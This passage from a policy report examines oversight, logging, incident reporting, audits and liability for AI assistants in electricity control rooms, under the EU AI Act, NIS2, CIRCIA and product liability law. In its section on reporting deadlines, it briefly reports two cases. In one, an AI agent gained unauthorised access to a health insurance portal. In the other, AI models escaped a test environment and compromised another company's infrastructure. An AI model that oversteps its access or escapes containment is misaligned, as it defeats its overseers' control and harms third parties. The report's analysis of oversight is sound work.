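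If the assistant has its own account, investigators can match each of its commands to the person who approved it, or establish that nobody did. The company can also withdraw the assistant's permissions at the substation without locking out the operator. A tool with several agents, such as CAISO's Genie, needs a separate identity for each one. Otherwise, engineers who find a misclassified outage request cannot tell whether one agent misread the notes or another chose the wrong past event for comparison.

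### What a log of outputs cannot show

Many systems record only the AI's output and the operator's click. If operators in each of two control rooms accepted 9,950 of 10,000 recommendations, the two logs would be practically identical, even if one group usually took several minutes and opened the live readings while the other clicked "accept" after five seconds.

The owner has to record how long each recommendation was on the screen and which other displays the operator opened to tell these control rooms apart. Nobody can compare a predicted load with a live reading in five seconds, so a run of acceptances that fast is strong evidence that the operator did not review the recommendations. A long delay is much weaker evidence that she did, because she may have been on the telephone. She may also have opened the display for Line B without reading it, particularly if she knows that her manager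 counts how often she opens it. The owner still needs tests with planted errors to measure how well operators review advice.

Such detailed logs also amount to surveillance of staff. Operators who expect managers to use every hesitation against them have an incentive to click quickly and leave the "reason" field blank. A company could let supervisors see figures for the whole team and restrict individual records to people investigating a particular event.

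### Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support the provider's monitoring after the sale and the deployer's monitoring during use. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties will apply to infrastructure systems from December 2027, with the exemption for older systems.

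Article 12 lists the minimum contents of a log, including the identity of the people who verified the result, for remote biometric identification but not for infrastructure. A provider could therefore argue that a log of the assistant's inputs and outputs is enough, even if it doesn't show which operator made the decision. The duty also concerns events that the AI system records about itself, so if the operator checks Line B on a separate screen, the owner has to connect the two sets of records on its own initiative.

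Keeping logs for six months is short for finding slow patterns. An engineer comparing the year's refusals at the end of December could find that the company had already deleted the March and June records, which pointed to late data from one substation. The words "suited to the system's purpose" probably mean a longer period for a control room, but the company decides that first, and a regulator may not examine the choice for years.

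The phrase "under its control" matters when the assistant runs in the provider's cloud, because the provider may hold the only complete log. A grid company that wants to investigate would then have to request the log from the provider whose product it suspects. The purchase contract should give the grid company its own copy, in a format it can read without the provider's software.

### Serious incidents under Article 73

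Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authority. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system's failure directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
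- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider normally has 15 days to report the incident after becoming aware of it. The limit falls to 10 days if somebody died, and to 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that does not yet know enough can send an incomplete report first.

A deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets as within 24 hours. Under the draft, if the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

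An indirect cause is enough, as in the draft's example of a doctor who harms a patient after relying on an AI system's incorrect analysis of a scan. An operator who opens a breaker on bad advice from an AI system is in a similar position. However, the draft excludes incidents that result from "unexpected errors by the system-users". A provider would have a weak argument that failing to check Line B was such an error, because Article 14 requires providers to design for automation bias, and so to expect errors of this kind.

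The word "irreversible" excludes far more incidents. The draft's examples include polluted water, the loss of records that nobody can reconstruct, and damage to a substation that would take years to replace. A blackout that hits 500,000 homes and ends the next morning would be serious but probably not irreversible. If a patient died because a ventilator lost power, the incident would count as a death, and the limit for reporting it would be 10 days instead of 2.

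Even the 2-day limit may rarely apply to the systems it seems designed for. Under Article 73(9), providers of Annex III systems report only breaches of fundamental rights if other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties. According to the Commission's draft, two directives covering electricity, water, gas, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure impose such duties. Latham & Watkins' summary, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, interprets the draft the same way. Under Article 73, a provider would still have to report a load-shedding system that used a proxy for household income and repeatedly cut off poor areas, but not a regional blackout the same system caused by relying on an outdated reading.

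The other duties are probably not equivalent, because they fall on the company that runs the infrastructure, while Article 73 applies to the company that made the AI. If a provider sells the same assistant to ten grid companies and it fails in the same way at three of them, only the provider is likely to notice the pattern. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, continued to list the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus became law, so the Commission can still change its mind.

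Where Article 73 does apply, the provider must also investigate, and until it has informed the authorities it may not alter the AI system in a way that could obscure the cause. The draft's examples are software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files. A grid company will want the fault repaired the same day. It can get a quick repair within this rule by having the provider save a copy of the model, its settings and the logs, notify the authority, and only then install the correction.

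### NIS2, CIRCIA and the OECD framework

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires the companies it covers to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) covers disruptions of any kind, from storms to sabotage. It also sets a 24-hour limit, and it includes incidents that could significantly disrupt an essential service, even if they don't.

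The United States passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its reporting duties have not yet taken effect. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Companies covered by the rule would have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but the public can't be sure which companies are covered until the government publishes the final version. The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

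The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) offers governments 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that a regulator in one country can compare its cases with those from another. The framework is voluntary and sets no deadline. The OECD also distinguishes an AI incident, which causes harm, from an AI hazard, which could have caused it.

### Which rules would capture the stopped recommendation

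In the record above, the assistant gave bad advice and the operator prevented the harm. The rules treat this event very differently:

| Rule | Who reports | Time limit | Does it capture the stopped recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | 2, 10 or 15 days | No, since no harm followed |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer | Without undue delay | Yes, if the event gives reason to think that the system presents a risk |
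| CER | Infrastructure owner | 24 hours | Possibly, because it covers potential disruption |
| NIS2 | Infrastructure owner | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month | Probably only as a voluntary report |
| CIRCIA, not yet in effect | Infrastructure owner | 72 hours | No, unless an attacker was involved |
| OECD framework | Whoever a government chooses | None | Yes, as a hazard |

Article 26(5) is the most promising of these rules. It requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system and inform the provider and the authority if the deployer has reason to think the system may endanger people's health or safety even when staff follow the instructions. But someone at the grid company must first conclude that one bad recommendation reveals such a risk. In the invented case, suspending the assistant costs €20,000 a day, so managers have a strong incentive to treat the recommendation as an isolated error.

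Under NIS2, an incident has to compromise data, systems or the services that depend on them. The company would probably classify a 12-minute delay in a reading as a near miss, which NIS2 defines separately and lets companies report voluntarily. One could argue, though, that the late reading is itself a data failure capable of causing severe disruption.

CIRCIA covers events that actually jeopardise an information system or its data "without lawful authority". The assistant had permission to use the old reading, so a fault of this kind would fall outside the definition even if it led to a blackout. If an attacker had delayed the reading, the company might have to report it, but the operator cannot tell at 14:09 whether the delay was a fault or an attack.

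Safety researchers generally want reports of near misses because these are more common than accidents and reveal the same weaknesses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, though it found no consensus on the definition as of July 2025. The EU's code of practice for makers of the largest general-purpose models also mentions near misses, but only as background. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company that reports a serious incident should include any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses.

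One reasonable objection to going further is the number of minor reports it could produce. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) records that, in the consultation on CIRCIA, companies complained that a broad definition would flood CISA with unimportant reports and collect sensitive information from victims. In the invented control room, operators catch 35 wrong recommendations a year. If 100 such control rooms each reported every one, a regulator would receive 3,500 reports a year, most of them about advice that would have wasted a little money.

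A better rule would depend on the worst plausible outcome. Owners could record every caught error, send the regulator a yearly count, and report individually only those that might have caused a cascade or endangered someone's life. If one caught error in ten met that test, the regulator would receive 350 individual reports, including one on the operator's refusal on Line B.

### When the reporting period starts

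Nearly all of these time limits start when a company becomes aware of an incident, which can be long after it happens. In June 2026, for example, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access was discovered in August, and the Australian government was notified in September.

Only monitoring could have shortened the time between June and August. A 24-hour reporting limit would not have helped, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Separate identities for AI systems help here too, since staff can search for everything one agent did instead of picking its actions out of ordinary traffic. It is unclear from the months alone whether the government waited days or weeks for a report after the discovery, but under a rule like NIS2's, an early warning would have been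 due the next day.

Reporting can also depend on the kind of harm an AI system causes. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act made this incident reportable but might not make future ones reportable.

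### Internal audits, independent audits and accident investigations

Incident reports cover events that somebody noticed, whereas audits can also find problems before they cause an event. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a rule that makers of the largest AI models should divide responsibility for risk into four parts: ownership, support and monitoring, oversight, and assurance. The rule does not bind grid companies, but the division would suit them. The head of system operations could own the risk of a wrong switching action, safety engineers could monitor it, and a board committee could oversee them all. Internal auditors would provide assurance by checking whether the others do what they claim. Auditors are unlikely to criticise the head of system operations freely if they report to that person, so they should report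 to the board.

Internal auditors know the company and can examine any record. Random samples help them find common faults, such as blank "reason" fields, but often miss rare ones. If 50 of the year's 10,000 recommendations were wrong, a random sample of 200 has a 36% chance of including none of them, and only a 26% chance of including any of the 15 that the operators missed. Auditors will find more errors if they select suspicious cases, such as recommendations that were accepted within ten seconds or based on readings more than a minute old.

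An independent auditor knows less about the control room than the staff do but has fewer loyalties. Outsiders may ask questions that colleagues no longer ask, such as why nobody has tested the stop control since its installation. They can also compare several companies. However, the company usually pays the auditor and has some influence over what the auditor sees. According to CISA, difficulty in tracing or explaining AI decisions can also complicate a regulator's audit.

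CISA suggests that owners either audit the security of their AI systems regularly or get proof that the supplier does. The grid company can use a supplier's audit to judge the software, but not to find out that its own connection to Line B is slow. EU law does not fill this gap, because under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers of the infrastructure systems in Annex III assess their own compliance, without an outside body, before they sell the system.

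Accident investigators usually have the strongest powers, such as demanding evidence from several companies at once. They can discover faults that no single company's records would reveal, such as protection systems across Spain disconnecting generators too early. They can also question the assumptions behind a design, as they did with Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react. An auditor who only confirmed that Boeing had completed its safety assessment would have missed that problem.

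Investigators start only after serious harm, and they work slowly. The final report on the Iberian blackout of April 2025 came out in 2026. An owner that routinely deletes its logs after six months could destroy evidence while investigators are still at work, so it should suspend deletion as soon as an incident occurs. The logs may also be used in court. In transport, many countries separate safety investigations from proceedings about blame, partly because witnesses speak more openly when they do not expect their statements to be used to convict them.

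### ISO/IEC 42001 and AAIGF-E

Auditors need a standard to assess organisations against, and the most widely known is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2023. It describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews that an organisation relies on to control its use of AI. An annex lists 38 controls, including one on event logs. An outside body can certify an organisation that meets the standard.

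Companies already hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A certificate is evidence that a company has, for example, a procedure for reviewing refused recommendations, but not that its operators notice when a reading is out of date. The standard is also meant for organisations of every kind, and CISA observes that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT rather than operational technology.

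AAIGF-E, a governance framework for the electricity sector published in the journal *Smart Cities* in 2026, has 111 controls. A sector framework can cover matters that a general one leaves out, such as what happens to a half-finished switching sequence, but it also takes more work. If each control took four hours a year to check, checking them all would take 444 hours, about a quarter of one full-time job. That would be a serious burden for a small municipal supplier, though a national grid company could manage it easily.

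Both lists seem to lack evidence from operation. A useful test would compare control rooms before and after they adopt the controls, and measure how many planted errors operators catch and how quickly the company repairs known faults. Until somebody publishes such results, an owner can use either list to find gaps but should not treat a completed list as proof that oversight works.

### Whistle-blowers

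Some faults never appear in the records. Suppose an engineer knows that readings from one substation often arrive late, and her manager has told her to leave the problem out of the risk register. An auditor who reads the register won't learn about the delays, so the company's customers depend on the engineer's willingness to report them.

Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the 2019 whistle-blower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to provide an internal reporting channel, and protects people who go straight to the authorities. An employer that then dismisses such a person must prove it had another reason. The protection for going to the press is narrower, applying mainly when the authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger.

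The directive protects people who report breaches of the law, but a dangerous system may be lawful. The engineer can hardly report a breach of Article 14 before that article applies, and she may never be able to if the assistant falls under the exemption for older systems. She could instead rely on other EU rules that the directive covers, including those on network security, but that is a lot of legal analysis to expect of an engineer. In the United States, separate federal laws protect workers in nuclear power, railways, drinking water and other fields, but it is less clear which would protect an engineer at an electricity grid company.

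Owners can offer more than the law requires. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator, is a good model. Pilots and controllers report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. A similar body for control rooms could accept the engineer's report without requiring her to show that anybody broke the law.

### Public scrutiny and security secrecy

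The engineer's evidence might include a diagram showing which substation has the slow connection, information that would also help an attacker. The same conflict between disclosure and security affects every incident report and audit. CIRCIA exempts companies' reports from freedom-of-information requests. This should make companies more willing to report, but customers may never learn why their power failed.

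Infrastructure companies can safely publish the number of faults in their systems, but publishing the location of an unrepaired fault is dangerous. For example, a grid company could report that its AI assistant made 10,000 recommendations last year, that operators refused 234 of them, that 35 of those refusals prevented an error, and that the company suspended the assistant twice. These figures would not identify any power line. An independent auditor with access to the full logs should check them, since the company benefits if they look good.

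A company can publish more detail once it has fixed the weakness. The published account of the Iberian blackout gives times to the second and names the provinces where power plants disconnected. If the grid company repairs the connection to Line B in June, it has little reason to withhold the explanation in December. A regulator could make this the default by setting a date for publishing each confidential report and requiring the company to justify keeping any passage secret for longer.

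## Who is responsible when an AI-supported decision causes harm

Suppose the operator in the invented case accepts the assistant's recommendation after all. Line B overloads, and she disconnects the district of 30,000 homes for three hours to save the rest of the grid. A patient dies when a ventilator's battery runs out. The logs show that the reading for Line B was 12 minutes old, but this does not establish who is responsible for the death, partly because "responsible" can mean several things.

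### Four questions about responsibility

- **Who had the task of preventing the harm?** The operator had to check the advice, an engineer had to keep the data connection working, and a manager had to provide enough staff.
- **Who must explain what happened?** The company owes the regulator and the patient's family an account, even if it did nothing wrong.
- **Who deserves punishment?** Usually only somebody who acted wrongly and knew, or should have known, what could happen.
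- **Who pays?** Often an employer or an insurer, which may have done nothing wrong itself.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, draw similar distinctions. They argue that AI can weaken people's sense of their own duties, their ability to explain their actions to each other, public bodies' ability to explain themselves to citizens, and society's ability to blame anyone fairly. Deciding who pays solves none of these problems. They warn that no-fault compensation can draw attention away from prevention, because a company that can easily afford to pay may change nothing.

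### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines can cause harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. His argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. An ordinary machine's manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user by describing what the machine will do. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the user is responsible. If it explodes, the manufacturer is.
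3. A machine that learns in operation changes its own rules, so the manufacturer cannot predict its behaviour and no manual can describe it.
4. Neither of them then has enough control to be responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias also considers having an expert check every output. He rejects this for software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, because nobody would need the software if an expert were available. Control rooms have experts, but his point applies wherever AI acts too fast for them to check its output.

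In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener objects that AI accidents leave too many responsible people rather than too few. In his view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. A careful lorry driver who hits a child through bad luck still owes the parents an explanation. When an automated vehicle kills someone, software engineers, testers, compliance staff and interface designers may all owe the same kind of explanation. Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers do not recognise this kind of responsibility. His argument also establishes only who must explain the harm, so Matthias could accept it and still maintain that nobody deserves blame.

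Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the responsibility gap predates machine learning. Large organisations have long caused harm that no single employee foresaw, a situation philosophers call "the problem of many hands". AI makes this worse because its workings are harder to understand. But a manager who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can be to blame for that decision.

This objection is persuasive for infrastructure. The assistant's error with Line B does not create the kind of gap Matthias describes, because any engineer could have foreseen that a late reading would produce bad advice. A better candidate would be a model that retrained itself overnight and then recommended something that no reasonable test would have revealed, although even then somebody decided to let it retrain itself. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept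 defective and proposes two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". At least the second term fits an operator who has to prevent an overload without the information to do so.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator in a "moral crumple zone" takes the blame for a failure despite having had only limited control, which protects the technology's reputation.

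One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down after control room operators shut off pumps that were cooling it. Newspapers blamed human error, but the operators had no direct indicator of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. They also had no indicator showing that a maintenance worker had left a valve in the wrong position two days earlier. Managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running.

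Elish finds a similar pattern in aviation. US rules make the pilot the final authority over an aircraft, while regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, the failure can therefore only be the pilot's. A grid company puts its operators in the same position if its procedures require them to verify every AI recommendation, however little time they have.

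Elish herself gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The harm came to light slowly, so investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the public heard of it. She expects operators to take the blame mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, which would include most blackouts. She writes about public perception, not legal liability. The main difficulty with her concept is that it does not show how much blame an operator deserves for a real mistake.

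### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Elish reports that the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges.

The NTSB found faults on both sides in its 2019 final report. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also set the car's original emergency braking to switch off whenever their software was driving.

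The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Its managers could review recordings of the drivers but rarely did.

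Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

The company therefore paid, while the criminal courts punished only the driver. Elish's prediction held up, but Vasquez was at fault, since watching the road was her job. It is fair to conclude that she was also punished for a system that Uber had made unsafe. The company had relied on one person to stay alert for long periods when nothing happened.

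### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to specify what would keep people responsible. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. They argue that having a human in the loop is not sufficient, because a person may press a button without enough information or any real alternative. They propose two necessary conditions instead.

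Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow fails this condition. It gave good answers for the wrong reason, and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The invented assistant has a similar defect because it responds to a stored figure for Line B, which usually but not always matches the load on the line.

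Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be the one operating the system. A drunk driver who can no longer react in time is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Likewise, responsibility for the invented case may trace back to whoever deployed the assistant without checking its data.

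A grid company could easily fail the tracing condition if an engineer knows that readings arrive late but the head of system operations, who signs for the assistant, does not. Neither person would then have both kinds of understanding the condition requires. Stating the delay in the document the head signs would be a simple remedy.

The main objection to the tracking condition is that it does not specify whose reasons count. The company wants to relieve congestion cheaply, the operator wants a stable grid, and the patient wants the ventilator to keep running. An assistant that always disconnected the cheapest district would track the company's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and note that a system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad goals. Their conditions help establish whether anyone was in control, but a regulator or legislature still has to decide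 which goals are acceptable.

### Duties along the AI Act's supply chain

The EU AI Act divides the task of preventing harm from high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign people to do so. Article 26 also requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system.

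Article 25 moves the provider's duties to another company in three situations:

- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A grid company that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to recommend switching actions could become a provider without intending to. The original provider must then co-operate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Article 25 also requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the providers need. Suppliers of free and open-source components are mostly exempt.

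These rules make it easier to identify who had which task, but they do not compensate anyone. Fines go to the state, and the AI Act gives the patient's family no claim for damages. In the United States, the law firm Pillsbury points out that the guidance from CISA and its partners also leaves liability open. The firm expects disputes about causation when nobody can reconstruct how an AI system reached its output.

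### The company and its managers

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, holds managers to account more directly. Under Article 20, the management bodies of the companies it covers must approve cybersecurity measures, oversee them and attend training. Member states must ensure that these managers "can be held liable" if the company breaches its cybersecurity duties. For the most important companies, authorities can seek a temporary ban on the chief executive if the company keeps ignoring their orders.

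The article would help if managers had refused to pay for basic protection and this had allowed attackers to delay the reading for Line B. It might also apply to an accidental delay, since NIS2 covers the reliability of information systems as well as attacks on them. But it is not a general rule on AI, and it probably does not cover a decision to employ too few operators.

NERC's reliability standards bind grid companies in North America, so it is safest to assume that a company is liable for letting a line exceed its limit, whether it followed an AI system, a spreadsheet or an engineer's judgement. Mondaq lists the factors NERC considers when it sets a penalty, including whether managers took part in an intentional violation or tried to conceal one, whether the company reported itself and co-operated, and whether it had a compliance programme. The way a company supervised its AI could therefore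 affect the size of the penalty, even if it does not affect liability. The law allows penalties of more than $1 million per violation per day, but this money does not compensate customers who lost power.

### Product liability from December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, lets injured people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving fault. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An AI assistant that a company installed in 2025 remains under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

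Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the evidence rules help them:

1. If the claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
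3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

A breach of Article 14 of the AI Act could therefore help the patient's family prove a defect. If the assistant falls under the Act's exemption for older systems, the family would have no such breach to rely on. They could still argue that a screen that hides the age of its readings does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect.

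The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It excludes property used only for business, and pure financial loss such as missed sales. Companies cannot claim under it. These limits matter a great deal in a blackout, which typically costs many people a little money and injures only a few.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault, including claims against organisations that use AI. Courts could have ordered these organisations to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that their fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Most claims against a grid company therefore fall under national law, and the evidence rules in the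 revised Product Liability Directive do not help customers who accuse the company of careless supervision.

### Limits on outage claims

Electricity companies often have special protection from claims, because one mistake can affect millions of customers and the cost would end up in everybody's bills. Under Germany's rules for low-voltage customers, a company that damages a customer's property through ordinary negligence owes that customer at most €5,000. The total for each event is also capped, with the cap rising to €40 million for the largest networks. The company owes nothing for purely financial losses if it proves that it acted neither intentionally nor with gross negligence.

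The table compares the claims that customers in the district could make, assuming that the assistant was defective and the company at fault.

| Loss | From the provider, under the revised directive | From the grid company, under German rules |
|---|---|---|
| A patient dies when a ventilator stops | Yes | Yes, without the €5,000 limit |
| Food worth €60 spoils in a household freezer | Yes | Yes, within the limits |
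| A bakery's €3,000 oven control burns out | No, it is business property | Yes, within the limits |
| The bakery loses €8,000 in sales | No, it is a financial loss | Only for intent or gross negligence |

If all 30,000 homes claimed the full €5,000, the total would be €150 million. A company with the €40 million limit would pay each home about €1,330. Most real claims after three hours would be far smaller. German energy law also excludes financial claims when a transmission company lawfully disconnects customers to prevent a collapse. It could be hard to decide whether this exclusion protects a company whose own mistake caused the emergency.

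American utilities commonly limit their liability through tariffs, the terms of service that a regulator approves. After New York's 1977 blackout, customers could recover damages from Con Edison only because a jury found the utility grossly negligent. Even so, New York's highest court rejected a claim in 1985 by a tenant who had fallen on a dark staircase, holding that Con Edison owed him no duty there because his landlord bought the electricity for the stairs. In 2023, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that sovereign immunity, which normally protects the state, also protects ERCOT in lawsuits over the 2021 winter storm.

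In Great Britain, electricity distribution companies generally owe customers a fixed payment when they take too long to restore supply, and customers do not have to prove fault. In normal weather, companies have at least 12 hours to restore supply before they owe the payment, so customers would receive nothing for a three-hour cut.

### If the operator approved bad advice in seconds

Suppose the operator had 15 minutes and clicked "accept" after five seconds. She was supposed to check Line B and did not, so she owes her employer an explanation. The company must answer to the regulator and the customers, because employers are generally liable for mistakes their staff make at work. Whether she deserves punishment depends on what was normal. If all her colleagues accept advice within five seconds, and managers have seen this in the logs, most of the fault lies with the managers. A prosecutor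 might still charge only the operator, as in Tempe.

The company pays first. In Germany, a household could probably claim for spoiled food, but the bakery would get nothing for its lost sales if the court considered one hasty click ordinary negligence. The patient's family could sue the company, the provider or both. The provider could not reduce what it owes the family by blaming the operator, because under the revised directive a third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. It could still argue that the software was not defective, but that would be difficult if the screen showed 99% confidence and hid the age of the reading, since the provider had to expect automation bias.

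The case against the operator is much weaker if the assistant displayed its advice when only seconds remained, because she had no real opportunity to check it. Whoever designed the procedure should be held responsible for that.

### If the provider changed the model without notice

Suppose the operator had learned that the assistant rejects readings more than a minute old. The provider removes that check in an overnight update and tells nobody. The next day she opens the breaker, believing the check is still in place. The provider was responsible for testing the change and updating the instructions, so it has the most to explain. If the update affects the system's compliance in a way the original assessment did not foresee, the AI Act treats it as a substantial modification, and the provider needs a new assessment.

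The revised directive is strongest in this case. A manufacturer remains liable for updates under its control, so the provider cannot avoid liability by showing that the software was safe when sold. Its contract with the grid company cannot limit what it owes the patient's family either.

The contract determines how much of its own losses the grid company can recover from the provider. Suppose the company pays €2 million to customers and for repairs, and the contract limits the provider's liability to one year's fees of €300,000. The company then bears the remaining €1.7 million, which it may try to recover through its prices. Mondaq warns that standard insurance policies may exclude losses related to AI. Pillsbury advises companies to require timely notice of model changes in their contracts. A stronger safeguard is to block installation of an update until an engineer at the grid company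 approves it.

Customers can claim the same kinds of loss from the provider as before, but their claims against the grid company are weaker because the company can argue that it did not know about the change and was not negligent. A court might still find the company careless for letting a supplier alter control-room software overnight without permission. In North America, the company could also still face penalties under NERC's standards, which require it to control changes to critical systems.

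### If management cut staff until review became nominal

Suppose managers cut the night shift from three operators to one, saving 5,840 working hours a year, and a storm then overloads three lines at once. The remaining operator has time to review only one of the AI's three recommendations, so she approves the other two unread, and one of those causes a blackout. The log contains three human approvals, although she exercised judgement in only one of them.

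The managers who cut the shift should answer for this, because they controlled staffing and she did not. Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, the company would probably be in breach of it for failing to give her the support she needed, and could face a fine. The AI Act does not punish the managers personally. National company law or criminal law might, if they ignored warnings, but a board, a finance department and a consultant may each bear only a small part of the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that liability based on individual fault works poorly when there are many small faults.

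The company would have to pay most of the compensation. Deliberately removing staff that a safety procedure depends on could be gross negligence, particularly if a simulator had already shown that one operator was too few. In Germany, the bakery could then claim its €8,000, and the €5,000 limit for damaged property would no longer apply. The provider would argue that its instructions required a properly staffed review, but its software might still be defective.

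The customers would have difficulty proving their case because the evidence, which consists of staffing plans, budget memos and simulator results, belongs to the company. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have helped them obtain some of it. Without the directive, they depend on their country's ordinary court procedure or on what a regulator publishes.

### Attributable responsibility and remedy

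In all three versions, some company answers for the decision, which meets the minimum in paragraph 35 of the UNESCO Recommendation. Dividing responsibility by role, as paragraph 42 requires, is harder. This works best for the unannounced update, where one organisation made an identifiable change, and worst for the staff cuts, where only the operator's name is in the log. Companies could correct this by recording who approved the staffing level alongside the AI system's authorisation.

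The result is worse on the remedy test. The family of the dead patient has a serious claim in the EU, though it may have to sue two companies and wait years. Most other customers can recover little or nothing, and the AI Act does not entitle them to an explanation either. This falls short of the redress UNESCO calls for. The OECD principles go only as far as a right to challenge an output, which is of little use to a household whose power is already back.

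A small automatic payment would be one way to improve this. Paying €20 to each of the 30,000 homes would cost €600,000, and residents would not have to prove anything. But the assistant saves €20,000 a day, so the company would recover that amount in 30 days and might accept an occasional blackout as a cost of using it. Such payments would therefore have to supplement fault-based claims and regulators' penalties, and they would not help the patient unless the company also paid for backup batteries for the 40 homes that need them.
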